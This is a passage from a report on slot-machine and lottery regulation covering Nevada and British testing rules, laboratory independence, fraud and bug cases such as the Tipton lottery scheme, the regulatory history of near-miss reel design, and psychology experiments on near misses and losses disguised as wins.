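Regulation 14 says that approval does not certify a device's "safety", which most likely means that Nevada does not guarantee that a machine will never shock someone or catch fire. Standard 1 requires that a machine not present a "physical safety, mechanical, electrical, or fire hazard" in normal use. An earlier section, headed "Safety", covered the same mechanical, electrical and fire hazards and warned about electric current leaking from the machine. The regulation and the first version of the standard both date from 1989, and the standard exists to implement the regulation. The disclaimer is therefore poor evidence of what the state believes about compulsive play, and is probably not an admission that approved machines can be addictive.

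Approval in this narrow sense does not imply that Nevada has checked a machine for psychological harm. The chair must consider state policy before approving a device and may revoke an approval if the device "could negatively impact" that policy. This wording is broad enough to cover harm to players, but Regulation 14 does not require manufacturers to submit any evidence about such harm.

Before approving equipment that transfers money from a bank to a machine, the Commission's chair must consider whether it supports responsible gambling features, such as limits on how much a customer can transfer in a given period. The Commission gives no similar instruction for approving the machine itself.

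### Monitoring actual returns in Britain

Since September 2016, Britain has required online operators to monitor the returns of their games. The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021) gives as the reason that faults in a game's design, programming or operation can escape the tests before release. A hash check would not find such a fault, but the game's payouts might reveal it.

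In the Commission's example, players stake £1,200,000 in a month on a game designed to return 91.68%, and win £1,085,000. The actual return is 90.42%, which is 1.26 percentage points below the designed return. At 95% confidence, the permitted difference is 1.96 times the standard error, so it shrinks as people play more games.

The game in the example has a standard deviation of 5.6 times the stake, which gives these tolerances:

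| Games played | Tolerance in percentage points | Would 90.42% raise an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4.91 | No |
| 400,000 | 1.74 | No |
| 700,000 | 1.31 | No |
| 800,000 | 1.23 | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | Yes |

The British method handles volatile games better than Nevada's check on skill machines, which applies the same 4-point limit however volatile the game is. Standard 1 requires only skill machines to run this check automatically, but all Nevada machines must record the total stakes and payouts needed for it.

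The Gambling Commission suggests checking a game's return over the previous 30 days, every day, and raising alerts automatically. Because a sound game will sometimes fail by chance, the Commission treats a single failure as a reason to investigate and repeated failures as stronger evidence of a fault. But repeated failures are weaker evidence when the window is rolling, because consecutive daily readings share 29 of their 30 days. A game that fails by chance on Monday will often fail again on Tuesday. Two failures a month apart would be much more informative.

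Operators must also avoid combining so much data that a fault is hidden. The Gambling Commission has seen errors in mobile games that did not exist in the versions they were adapted from. Suppose the mobile version of the example game pays 5 points too little and accounts for 200,000 of a million plays at equal stakes. The overall return falls by one point, just within the tolerance of 1.10. Measured separately, the mobile version is 5 points low, well outside its tolerance of 2.45.

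If an investigation confirms an error, the operator must report it to the Commission. An approved laboratory audits the monitoring every year at companies that produce games and arrange their testing. Operators must also investigate complaints, because players often notice faults first. The Commission requires monitoring because tests can miss errors, so an operator may not answer a complaint just by saying that the game passed its tests.

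## Who does the testing, and what has enforcement caught or missed?

Code reviews, hash checks and return calculations are only as reliable as the people who carry them out. In Nevada, many of those people work for private laboratories, which negotiate their fees with the companies whose games they test.

### The laboratory and its customer

Nevada's rules for private laboratories took effect in May 2012. A manufacturer can use any laboratory registered to test its type of product. GLI competes with laboratories such as BMM Testlabs for this work, so a strict laboratory could lose customers to a lenient one.

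The Nevada Gaming Commission tries to prevent this by setting conditions on who may test and how. A laboratory that tests gaming devices needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The ban on financial ties and design work also covers the laboratory's owners, directors and employees, although the laboratory may sell manufacturers other kinds of advice. Anyone who joins the laboratory within a year of working for a manufacturer must wait another year before testing any game they worked on for that manufacturer.

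The Board must approve the test methods before the laboratory uses them. The laboratory's own employees must do the testing unless the chair agrees to an exception. If a customer tries to influence a result improperly, the laboratory must tell the Board at once. Board staff also have "immediate and unfettered access" to the laboratory's premises.

The chair can also revoke a laboratory's registration, and if the Commission finds the laboratory unsuitable, manufacturers and casinos must stop dealing with it. The games it certified could then lose their approval, so a manufacturer that picks a careless laboratory risks its own products.

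The Commission's rules are less specific about checking laboratories' finished work. The Board must visit each laboratory "periodically" to evaluate its results, but the rules set no interval. The Board may, but need not, set up a system for judging the quality of certifications. The Board's own laboratory evaluates each new device, so a private laboratory that reports an obviously false result risks being caught. But the rules for private laboratories do not require anyone to repeat the tests on a random sample of certified games.

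### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Good evidence on whether such safeguards work comes from a different industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been hiring and paying private auditors to measure their emissions.

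On paper, the rules for auditors were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Nevada does not place that limit on its laboratories. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report and cancel that auditor's reports on other factories.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent technical staff from engineering colleges to make unannounced measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, the fine solids in smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, but the college staff found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the staff found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

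Audit prices also suggest that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers picked about half of them at random to follow a new system, which required them to accept an auditor chosen by lot. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, and the engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the rechecks, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of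 them rechecked.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution under the new system than under the old, so recruiting better firms cannot explain the result. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the study, reports an average fall of 28%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

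Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Factories still pay for their own audits, but software now picks the auditor and the fee is fixed.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, rechecks do little if factories can keep rehiring a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

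Gaming laboratories may be more reliable than Gujarat's auditors because a false certificate is easier to prove later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a game's program stays the same, so another laboratory could compile the code and recalculate the return years afterwards. However, gaming laboratories face the same commercial pressure as the auditors, and Gujarat shows that qualifications and severe penalties are weak protection when nobody repeats the work. A regulator could check the laboratories' reliability by sending a random sample of certified games to a second laboratory without telling the first. There is the same doubt about outside evaluators of AI when the developer chooses them.

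### Altered odds

When a laboratory finds a fault in a game, the manufacturer can fix it before any casino installs the game, so these successes rarely make the news. The public record therefore consists mostly of frauds and failures. It is too skewed to reveal how often testing goes wrong, but it is useful for seeing which kinds of wrongdoing get past the tests and what exposes them.

American Coin was Nevada's fourth-largest "slot route" operator, meaning that it placed its machines on other businesses' premises. It had more than 1,000 in Las Vegas. Larry Volk, a programmer there, told the authorities that the operators had instructed him to alter the chips in video poker machines so that they would never pay the largest prize. The allegation covered about 300 machines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Accomplice in slaying of slot programmer*. The newspaper's *Romano contends board didn't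 reveal evidence* says that regulators accused the company of placing rigged machines at 60 locations between 1986 and 1989.

The company closed, and its three owners gave up their licences and paid $1 million between them in February 1990. Frank Romano, one of the three, later argued that regulators had withheld evidence that he was not involved, but the regulators denied this. In October 1990 a gunman shot Volk dead outside his home. Two people eventually pleaded guilty to conspiring in the murder.

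Players had almost no chance of noticing the fraud. In ordinary video poker, the top prize goes to a royal flush, which comes up about once in 40,000 hands. Someone playing 600 hands an hour would wait 67 hours for one on average, so a long wait would not prove cheating. The prize is usually about 800 times the stake, and removing it lets the operator keep roughly another 2% of all the money staked.

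The machines' own records would have been more revealing. If a fair machine played 3,300 hands a day, roughly what today's average Nevada machine would play, the chance of it dealing no royal flush would take 56 days to fall to 1%. But 300 fair machines would play 990,000 hands a day between them and should deal about 25 royal flushes, so a single day without any would have been overwhelming evidence of a fault.

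Testing the game before approval could not have caught a chip that someone altered afterwards. Comparing the chip with the approved version would have revealed the change in minutes, and Nevada's machines now make that comparison themselves. The present system handles swapped software better than any other kind of cheating.

The penalty looks modest beside a later one. In 2014 the Peppermill casino in Reno also agreed to pay $1 million (Associated Press, 2014) because one of its analysts had used a special key at 11 casinos. The key showed how much competitors' machines paid back but could not change a game.

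### Insiders

Hash checks are much weaker against the people who write the software or run the checks. Ronald Harris, a technician in the Nevada Gaming Control Board's electronics division, wrote a program that spread through the laptops Board agents used to check slot machines in casinos. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program installed itself on the machine, which would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet a certain sequence of coins.

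By late 1994 Harris had a second method that didn't involve altering the machines. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, he could predict the results of some electronic games, and he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in under five minutes. They then went after a larger prize and won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City, but police arrested McNeal before the casino had paid, and Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas.

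A judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but said nobody knew the real total. Harris also became the first former regulator in Nevada's "black book" of people barred from casinos (Las Vegas Sun, *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*).

Testers who only played the game would probably have missed the first method, since they were unlikely to insert the right sequence of coins. An inspector could have found the extra program by comparing files, but only with equipment that Harris had not touched. That check would have missed the second method, because the approved software was in place and working as designed. The remedy is the cryptographic generator that Nevada will require in newly approved machines from January 2027, some 32 years after the arrests. Harris worked for the state, so having the state employ testers does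 not prevent this sort of fraud.

Eddie Tipton did something similar on a larger scale. He was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, an organisation owned by American state lotteries, and wrote the software for the random number generators it sold to them. Lotteries rely on the same kind of outside review as gaming machines, and Tipton evaded it.

Wisconsin received three of the generators in 2004. Analysts later found an altered file in them, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) explains how it worked. The file took control only after 8 p.m. on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, and only if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday. It then calculated the "random" numbers from facts Tipton knew, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. Tipton wrote sets of numbers on index cards for a friend, Robert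 Rhodes, who used them to win a $2 million jackpot in December 2007. Rhodes chose a smaller cash prize, which came to $783,257 after tax.

Statistical testing was very unlikely to find this. The three dates fall on a draw day less than once a year on average, so the altered routine decided fewer than 1% of the drawings, and the generator behaved normally for the rest. A laboratory could have collected a billion numbers during office hours without triggering the routine.

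A programmer reading the altered code might have spotted the change, but the outside reviewers had seen a different file. The analysts found that the file in Wisconsin's machines did not match the one the association would have submitted for verification. Rhodes told investigators that Tipton had compiled the program on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had still slipped in his own file, with the same size and checksum as the real one.

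This is a co-defendant's second-hand account, but technically plausible. Simple checksums are meant to catch accidental damage, and a skilled programmer can adjust a file until it produces the checksum he wants. Even a stronger check, such as Nevada's hashes, helps only if someone independent calculates the hash on the installed machine and compares it with a copy the insider cannot reach. In Wisconsin, Tipton sometimes had remote access to the generators to service them, and he was present at a few security audits.

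The fraud came to light through a winning ticket for a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot, drawn in December 2010. Tipton had bought the ticket, and Rhodes tried to claim the money through third parties. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay until it had answers to basic questions. Investigators eventually released a shop's video of the purchase, and an employee of the association recognised Tipton, Iowa State University reported.

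Even then, prosecutors had no digital evidence, because other computers Tipton had worked on no longer existed or had been wiped, according to Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*. But Wisconsin had locked its generators away in 2013. When the analysts recreated the conditions of four suspect drawings on those machines, they got the exact winning numbers for all four.

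The Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's first conviction, from 2015, because the prosecution had come too late (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). He pleaded guilty to a broader charge in the summer of 2017, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $2 million (FOX6 News, *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*).

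Tipton had to repay what the scheme had paid out, but ordinary players had also bought tickets for drawings that were not random. One of them, who had spent $45 on the 2010 drawing, sued the association for negligence in the *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), filed in the Iowa District Court for Polk County, and argued that it should refund every ticket for a rigged game. The petition contains allegations, not findings, but it points to a structural weakness in that the association built and supplied the generators and also employed the man responsible for their security. The Iowa Lottery responded to the investigation by dividing duties among its own staff more strictly.

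Casino employees can also steal without changing a game's odds. At the Orleans in Las Vegas, three slot workers allegedly manipulated the software that prints payout tickets, while two accomplices posed as customers and cashed them. They took more than $1 million from September 2006, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Thieves Inside the Machine*, and one technician pleaded guilty. Testing a game's random numbers or return would not expose such a theft. A casino is more likely to find it by comparing the tickets it cashes with the winnings its machines record.

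### Mistakes in approved software

Some faults arise without fraud. In 2009 John Kane, a gambler, discovered a bug in Game King, a very popular video poker machine in Las Vegas. By pressing the buttons in a certain order, he could win a hand at a low stake and be paid as if he had bet much more. About three months later, staff at the Silverton casino became suspicious as he won repeated jackpots, the eighth worth $8,200. Federal prosecutors charged him but later dropped the case.

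A hash check could not have caught this bug, because the faulty program was the approved one. A calculation from the PAR sheet could not have caught it either, because the bug lay in how the machine handled a change of stake after a win. Reviewers might have found it in the source code, or by trying many unusual sequences of button presses, but a complex program allows far more sequences than anyone can try.

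The casino found the bug because it was losing money and had cameras, accounts and security staff to find out why. Players on American Coin's machines could see only their own results. Casinos and players are therefore much more likely to catch mistakes that favour the player than mistakes that favour the house. Britain's monthly comparison of actual and designed returns helps correct this imbalance, because an operator must investigate a shortfall even if nobody complains.

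### Covered buttons and misleading reels

In 2018 the gambling regulator in the Australian state of Victoria fined Crown Melbourne, a large casino, A$300,000 for changing 17 machines without approval. In a trial the year before, the casino had covered some of the buttons with plates, which hid some of the betting options from players. Because the plates didn't change the software, the machines would have passed a hash check and a test of their random numbers. Someone had to look at the front of the machine to see that customers faced a different choice of bets from the one the regulator had approved.

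Certification is least useful against a design that meets every technical standard but may still harm or mislead people. Shonica Guy, a former regular player, sued Crown and the manufacturer Aristocrat over a game called Dolphin Treasure. One of her arguments was that the game misled players because its fifth reel held more symbols than the other four, which made some wins less likely than they appeared. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the case, *Guy v Crown Melbourne*, in 2018.

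A laboratory would have no reason to object to such reels. Lobstermania's reels also differ in length. The arithmetic can be correct while players misjudge their chances, and whether that matters is a question of policy. Regulators have occasionally taken up that question. The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against near-miss machines made by the manufacturer Universal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*.

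## What did regulators decide about near misses?

Near misses, which are losing results that look close to winning ones, remained legal in Nevada after the Nevada Gaming Commission voted against Universal. The state banned one way of producing them but still allowed another, which American manufacturers were already using. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, traced this history through transcripts of the state's hearings in 1983, 1988 and 1989.

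### Virtual reels

The stops on a mechanical reel are equally likely, so anyone who can see the whole reel can work out the odds. But three reels of 22 stops have only 10,648 combinations, which limits how large a prize the machine can pay. In 1984 Inge Telnaes received a patent for a way around this limit. The program draws each result from a longer list, called a virtual reel, and the designer maps each position on that list to a physical stop. Telnaes wrote that it was important to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law.

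Harrigan (2007), in *Slot machine structural characteristics*, analysed a sample game published by Wilson, an employee of the manufacturer IGT. Each reel has 22 visible stops and 64 virtual ones. On the first reel, the most valuable symbol, the double 7, and the least valuable, the single bar, each occupy 2 visible stops, but the double 7 has only 2 virtual stops while the single bar has 14. The table shows how often each symbol lands on the payline, the row that decides the prize, and in the rows next to it.

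| Symbol on the first reel | Share of visible stops | On the payline | Just above it | Just below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double 7 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Single bar | 9.1% | 21.9% | 9.4% | 6.3% |

The game's true return is 85.6% of the stake. If the visible reels set the odds, it would return 185% to someone playing one coin, and a player judging by the row just above the payline would expect 193%.

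### The warnings of 1983

In 1983 Elsinore asked Nevada's Gaming Control Board to approve virtual reels. For almost three months, it had been testing 44 nickel machines with 88 virtual stops on each reel at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Elsinore's president, Bob Maxey, said that virtual reels made it possible to offer nickel players a $2,500 jackpot, and that video slots already had the same freedom.

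The arithmetic supports Maxey. If a spin cost a nickel and one combination won the $2,500 jackpot (50,000 nickels), a machine with 22-stop reels would pay out 470% of stakes through the jackpot alone. With 88-stop reels, the jackpot would come up once in 681,472 spins and cost about 7% of stakes.

Later games did not always use virtual reels for this purpose. Phantom of the Opera, a game in Ontario's casinos, paid a jackpot of 1,000 credits on a one-credit bet, at odds of one in 114,131. Harrigan points out that a game with only 10,648 combinations could easily pay that much. The jackpot would cost about 9% of stakes.

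Rival manufacturers warned the Board that the machines would mislead players. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics, a self-described "sophisticated player", had told a visiting relative to play for the $2,500 jackpot because he thought so large a prize must be a mistake. He felt cheated and told the Board that Elsinore owed him and his relative their money back. Alan Maiss, president of Bally's Nevada distributor, wrote that a reel showing four sevens but playing as if it had one would visually mislead the player. IGT's lawyer, Ray Pike, considered it a "phantom symbol" and "false advertising" if a jackpot appeared in the rows next to the payline four times as often as the computer's odds justified.

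Bally and IGT also told the Board they would want to make such machines if it allowed them. Pike called phantom symbols a "competitive advantage". The warnings were therefore partly a request for equal treatment, but a company that expects a display to attract customers has some reason to think the display influences them.

The Board unanimously approved virtual reels. One member, Hyte, saw "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem", and argued that video machines already on the market had a worse one. Hyte also opposed labelling machines with their odds, arguing that it would take away the mystery and excitement.

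Pike had been assured that Elsinore's machines did not show winning symbols disproportionately often above and below the payline. Hyte found this reassuring, saying that players would see about as many jackpot symbols there as on a regular 22-stop machine. But a machine that showed jackpot symbols above and below the payline as often as a 22-stop machine, while using 88-stop odds on the payline itself, would produce exactly the phantom symbols that Pike had described.

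### Clustering

Virtual reels produce extra near misses only when the designer uses clustering, which means assigning many virtual stops to the blanks beside a valuable symbol. On a 72-stop reel that Harrigan analyses, the top symbol has one virtual stop, while the blanks on either side of it have five each. On average, in 72 spins, the symbol lands on the payline once, just above it five times and just below it five times.

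The game could have the same odds without this arrangement. In the 64-stop game, the four blanks beside the double 7s take up 16 of the first reel's 29 blank stops. The designer could move 12 of those stops to a blank between two bar symbols without changing the odds of any prize, because a blank would still come up just as often. The double 7 would then land just above the payline in 2 spins out of 64 instead of 8.

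Clustering makes the machine look about as generous as a mechanical one. With clustering, a double 7 appears somewhere in the first reel's three visible rows on 28% of spins, compared with 27% on a mechanical reel with the same 22 symbols. But the mechanical reel would put it on the payline nearly three times as often.

### Universal's second decision

Universal's program, by contrast, first decided whether the player had won. After a loss, it chose a losing picture from a table, often one with high-paying symbols on the payline itself. A 1988 Los Angeles Times news brief, *A Tokyo-based slot machine distributor is under*, described another version for machines with five lines. A player who had bet on only two lines might see a jackpot on one of the other three, which would be a reason to bet more next time.

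In 1989 the Commission ordered Universal to alter its machines, which made up nearly 10% of the 122,000 in Nevada, by the end of the year. Casinos could keep using them in the meantime. Robert Peccole, the only commissioner who voted against the order, objected that the Commission was declaring the machines basically illegal and then leaving them in use for months.

At the hearing, Pike admitted that IGT's machines had "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline. "But we haven't toyed with the pay line," Pike said, according to the Los Angeles Times. Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, replied that the distinction was like the difference between being two and three months pregnant. Schreck also accused IGT of stirring up feeling against a Japanese competitor.

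Ed Allen, who ran the Board's laboratory, gave the best reason for treating the payline as special. He said that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting the winning symbols on the payline over many spins. This is possible on a clustered machine. In the 64-stop game, the double 7 has 2, 2 and 3 virtual stops on the three reels, so the jackpot comes up once in about 21,800 spins. At 600 spins an hour, someone who counted double 7s on the payline for ten hours could estimate those odds with a typical error of about 12%, even though the jackpot comes up only about every 36 hours. On Universal's machines, the same count would have made the jackpot seem far more likely than it was, because the program kept adding high-paying symbols to losing results.

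However, few gamblers count symbols for ten hours, and a designer can create near misses on the payline without a second decision. The Los Angeles Times reported that three-reel machines had long carried more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third. Suppose each reel has 64 virtual stops and four of them are sevens. Three sevens come up once in 4,096 spins, and a near miss, with sevens on only the first two reels, comes up about once in 273. If the designer puts eight sevens on each of the first two reels and one on the third, the jackpot odds stay the same but the near miss comes up about once in 65 spins.

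### What the ban covered

After the case, the Commission banned any "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player" once the machine had selected the outcome. Harrigan notes that Regulation 14 also required the chance of a symbol appearing in a given position to be constant. Clustering met this requirement because the chances could differ between positions as long as they never changed. For example, a double 7 could have a 3.1% chance of landing on the payline and a 12.5% chance of landing just above it.

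Nevada's regulators knew about clustering when they allowed it to continue. Allen had described it at the hearings, and the Board's lawyer called it "an acceptable deviation" because manufacturers had originally needed it to offer jackpots. Commissioner Lewis said near misses were present in nearly every machine in the state and hoped the Commission "would not tinker with that".

Harrigan objects that these officials treated near misses as an unavoidable side effect of virtual reels. The example of the 12 blank stops shows that the objection is right, because larger jackpots need long virtual reels but not extra blanks beside the jackpot symbol. Harrigan suggests that regulators require exactly one blank stop on each side of every paying symbol, and asks them to reconsider whether to allow virtual reels and clustering at all. The concern is that a misleading display may contribute to problem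 gambling, though in 2007 Harrigan knew of no published experiment on clustering itself.

The ban was easy to check, because a reviewer can find a second decision in the source code. But it covered a technique rather than an effect, and manufacturers could produce similar displays by other means. A ban on one retention technique in chatbots could have the same weakness.

### Limits on the number of near misses

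Regulators can also limit how often near misses occur. GLI's standard, GLI-11, once capped the "award symbol ratio" at 9:1. Harrigan describes this ratio as how often a symbol lands on one side of the payline divided by how often it lands on the payline itself, so the 72-stop reel has a ratio of 5.

GLI removed the cap in November 2000, less than a year after it created the standard. The stated reason, in the revision history of Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* (2000), was that the rule "inhibited one type of technology disproportionately to all the others". GLI probably meant machines with physical reels and virtual odds. If so, the reason was weak, because any limit on clustering mainly affects machines that use it.

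Ontario's draft standards of 2007 had a similar limit for games with a single payline. For each time a complete jackpot symbol landed on the payline, it could appear next to the payline at most 12 times on average. The 72-stop reel, with an average of ten, would pass. A laboratory could check this from the reel layout without studying any players, but the number is a policy choice, and a limit of 12 still allows many near misses.

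The written standards in Australia and New Zealand went further. The 2007 version prohibited misleading displays and gave as an example a machine that "improperly" indicates a near miss. Harrigan reads this as a ban on near misses. The ban can't cover all of them, because some occur by chance on any reel, so someone has to decide which are improper.

### Nevada's rules today

Regulation 14 no longer bans secondary decisions. The Nevada Gaming Commission appears to have deleted the ban in 2015, when it rewrote the minimum standards to accommodate games of skill. Its *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015) replaced much of the section that contained the ban, without giving a specific reason for dropping it. The ban was already missing from the text that the Nevada Gaming Control Board proposed to amend in December 2025. The regulation also no longer requires constant probabilities, although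 machines that imitate live games such as poker must still match the real odds or disclose the difference.

The Nevada Gaming Commission's current regulation, dated August 2026, requires machines to display the game outcome in an "accurate and non-misleading manner" (section 14.040). A regulator could use this requirement against a machine like Universal's. But the regulation defines "game outcome" as "the final result of the wager", so the manufacturer could argue that a losing display full of sevens accurately shows a loss.

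The Nevada Gaming Control Board's Standard 1 does not contain the ban either. Its closest equivalent covers features in which the player makes a choice. In these features, the game may not display a losing result that the player had no chance of receiving. If the prize is the same whatever the player chooses, the game may not reveal other prize values at the end. For example, if a player opens one of five boxes and wins $5, an amount the program had fixed in advance, the machine may not open the other boxes to reveal a $500 prize. The rule prevents a false near miss much like Universal's, but does not cover an ordinary spin of the reels.

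Two other rules in Standard 1 have less effect. One requires every reel symbol on display to be available for random selection unless the game's rules provide otherwise, but a symbol assigned to just one virtual stop in 72 complies. The other bans calling a win "overdue", but a jackpot symbol just above the payline can give the same impression without words.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's 2026 revision also removed a rule about the layout of physical reels. According to the Board's January draft, each blank had to take up at least 40% of the average length of a stop and contain no part of a neighbouring symbol. The rule limited how close a jackpot symbol could come to the payline when a blank landed there, but not how often a jackpot symbol stopped nearby.

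The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Revisions to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), announced in September, concern other standards and would not restore the ban. The Board's chair could still reject a machine like Universal's as misleading or contrary to state policy. But the chair would have to make that case for each machine, whereas the old rule banned the technique outright.

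## Do design features make gambling harder to stop?

When Nevada's regulators debated near misses in 1989, they argued mainly from how the machines worked. Psychologists have since tested near misses and several other features on players, but discussions of the results often treat three different claims as one. The claims are that a feature changes what players feel or believe, that it makes them play longer or bet more, and, most seriously, that it causes gambling disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis for people who keep gambling despite the damage it does to their lives.

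The experiments support the claim about feelings and beliefs fairly well. Their results on length of play conflict, and no experiment lasted long enough to test whether a feature causes gambling disorder.

### Near misses

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot encourages people to keep playing, at no cost to the machine's owner. On this theory, symbols that players associate with winning become rewarding in themselves, an effect psychologists call conditional reinforcement.

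Kassinove and Schare (2001) ran one of the most cited tests of whether near misses prolong play. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch describe and criticise it in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2019). People played 50 spins for money on a simulated four-reel machine, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The machine then stopped producing wins and near misses, and the experimenters counted how many more spins each person chose to play. The 30% group played 10.3 more spins on average, compared with 5.9 in the 15% group and 6.7 in the 45% group.

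The largest of these differences is about 26 seconds of play at six seconds a spin, or roughly 0.44 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a small to medium effect. The standard deviation was larger than the average in every group, so a few people who played for an unusually long time could have produced much of the difference. The effect is also odd because it appeared in a phase without any near misses.

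In the final phase of their experiment, Côté and colleagues kept near misses for one group and removed them for another. The group that still saw near misses played longer. But during the first 48 spins, a near miss had come just before each of the nine wins. There were only 12 near misses in those spins, so each one meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, compared with about 19% overall. Players had learned that near misses predicted wins, which isn't true on any real slot machine.

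Attempts to repeat these results have mostly been unsuccessful. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments and found an effect of near-miss frequency in only one, where the most effective rate was 66%. In a study by MacLin and colleagues, people played longest when the near-miss rate was 45%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even so, *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites MacLin's study as support for the 30% figure, and *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* presents that figure as an established finding.

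Pisklak and colleagues ran their own tests on pigeons and students. In each of two experiments, eight pigeons pecked at a simple slot machine for food, and then the researchers replaced the wins with either near misses or losses that looked less like wins. The birds pecked less with near misses in one experiment (613 pecks against 784) and more in the other (678 against 573), but neither difference was significant.

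The human version recruited 296 students, of whom 178 played past the 300th spin, when the wins stopped. How long they continued did not differ significantly according to whether near misses or other losses replaced the wins. The data fitted "no effect" about 2.4 times as well as the alternative, which is only weak evidence for no effect. A study would need about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed.

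The students' game was also unusually generous. A spin cost 5 cents and one in five paid 40 cents, so the game returned 160% of stakes until the wins stopped. Students who had grown used to making money may have reacted to the change differently from slot players, who are used to losing.

A further experiment by the same researchers casts doubt on the method, and so on both its positive and negative results. They taught pigeons that a particular colour meant food. The birds clearly learned this, but showing them the colour did not make them peck longer once the food stopped. If a signal that actually predicts food fails this test, a near miss could fail it too and still affect gamblers in some other way.

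Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, had 40 volunteers play a two-reel game with a 50p prize. After each spin, the volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue. Near misses pleased them less than other losses but made them keener to continue, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Near misses made them keener only when they, rather than the computer, had picked the winning symbol. Clark and colleagues suggest that people mistake a near miss for a sign of growing skill, as it would be in archery or basketball.

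They also scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers. Near misses raised activity in the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, areas that also responded to wins. The insula's response was stronger in people who scored higher on a questionnaire about mistaken gambling beliefs, though a correlation among 15 people is unreliable.

Larger studies have confirmed the effect on motivation. *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling* (Palmer, Ferrari and Clark, 2024) reports four online experiments with 148 to 172 people each and hypotheses registered in advance. Near misses made people more eager to continue, quicker to start the next spin and more willing to raise their bets. But players rated near misses as more pleasant than other losses, the reverse of the 2009 result, so the wish to continue doesn't seem to depend on frustration.

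Near misses may increase the urge to gamble without leading people to gamble more. In a 2020 replication of *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, Stange and Dixon gave 138 people a winning scratch card, followed by either a near miss or an ordinary loss. The participants could then cash out or risk all their winnings on another card. Near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the number of people who bought another card. Sundali and colleagues analysed casino records from 36 electronic roulette players and found no sign that near misses led to longer play or more bets.

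Two reviews reached different conclusions from much of this evidence. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017) reviewed 51 studies in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* and concluded that near misses motivate and extend play, and that Queensland's ban on deliberately designing them seemed justified. Pisklak and colleagues considered the evidence on persistence inconclusive, and they have the better case on that point. Three of the studies Barton and colleagues reviewed found that near misses extended a session, but two of these are Kassinove and Schare's and Côté's, and three others found no effect on how many times people gambled.

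### Losses disguised as wins

A player who bets on many lines at once often wins on one of them but loses money on the spin as a whole. On Lobstermania, someone might bet 75 credits across 15 lines and get 25 back. The machine flashes the winning symbols and chimes as it counts up the 25 credits, although the player has lost 50 credits, or $2.50. A designer at Silicon Gaming described the principle to Schüll as "Positive reinforcement hides loss".

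Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, calculated how often this happens on Lobstermania.

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Losses with no payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

When a player bets on all 15 lines, the machine signals a win on about a third of spins, but the player loses money on more than half of those.

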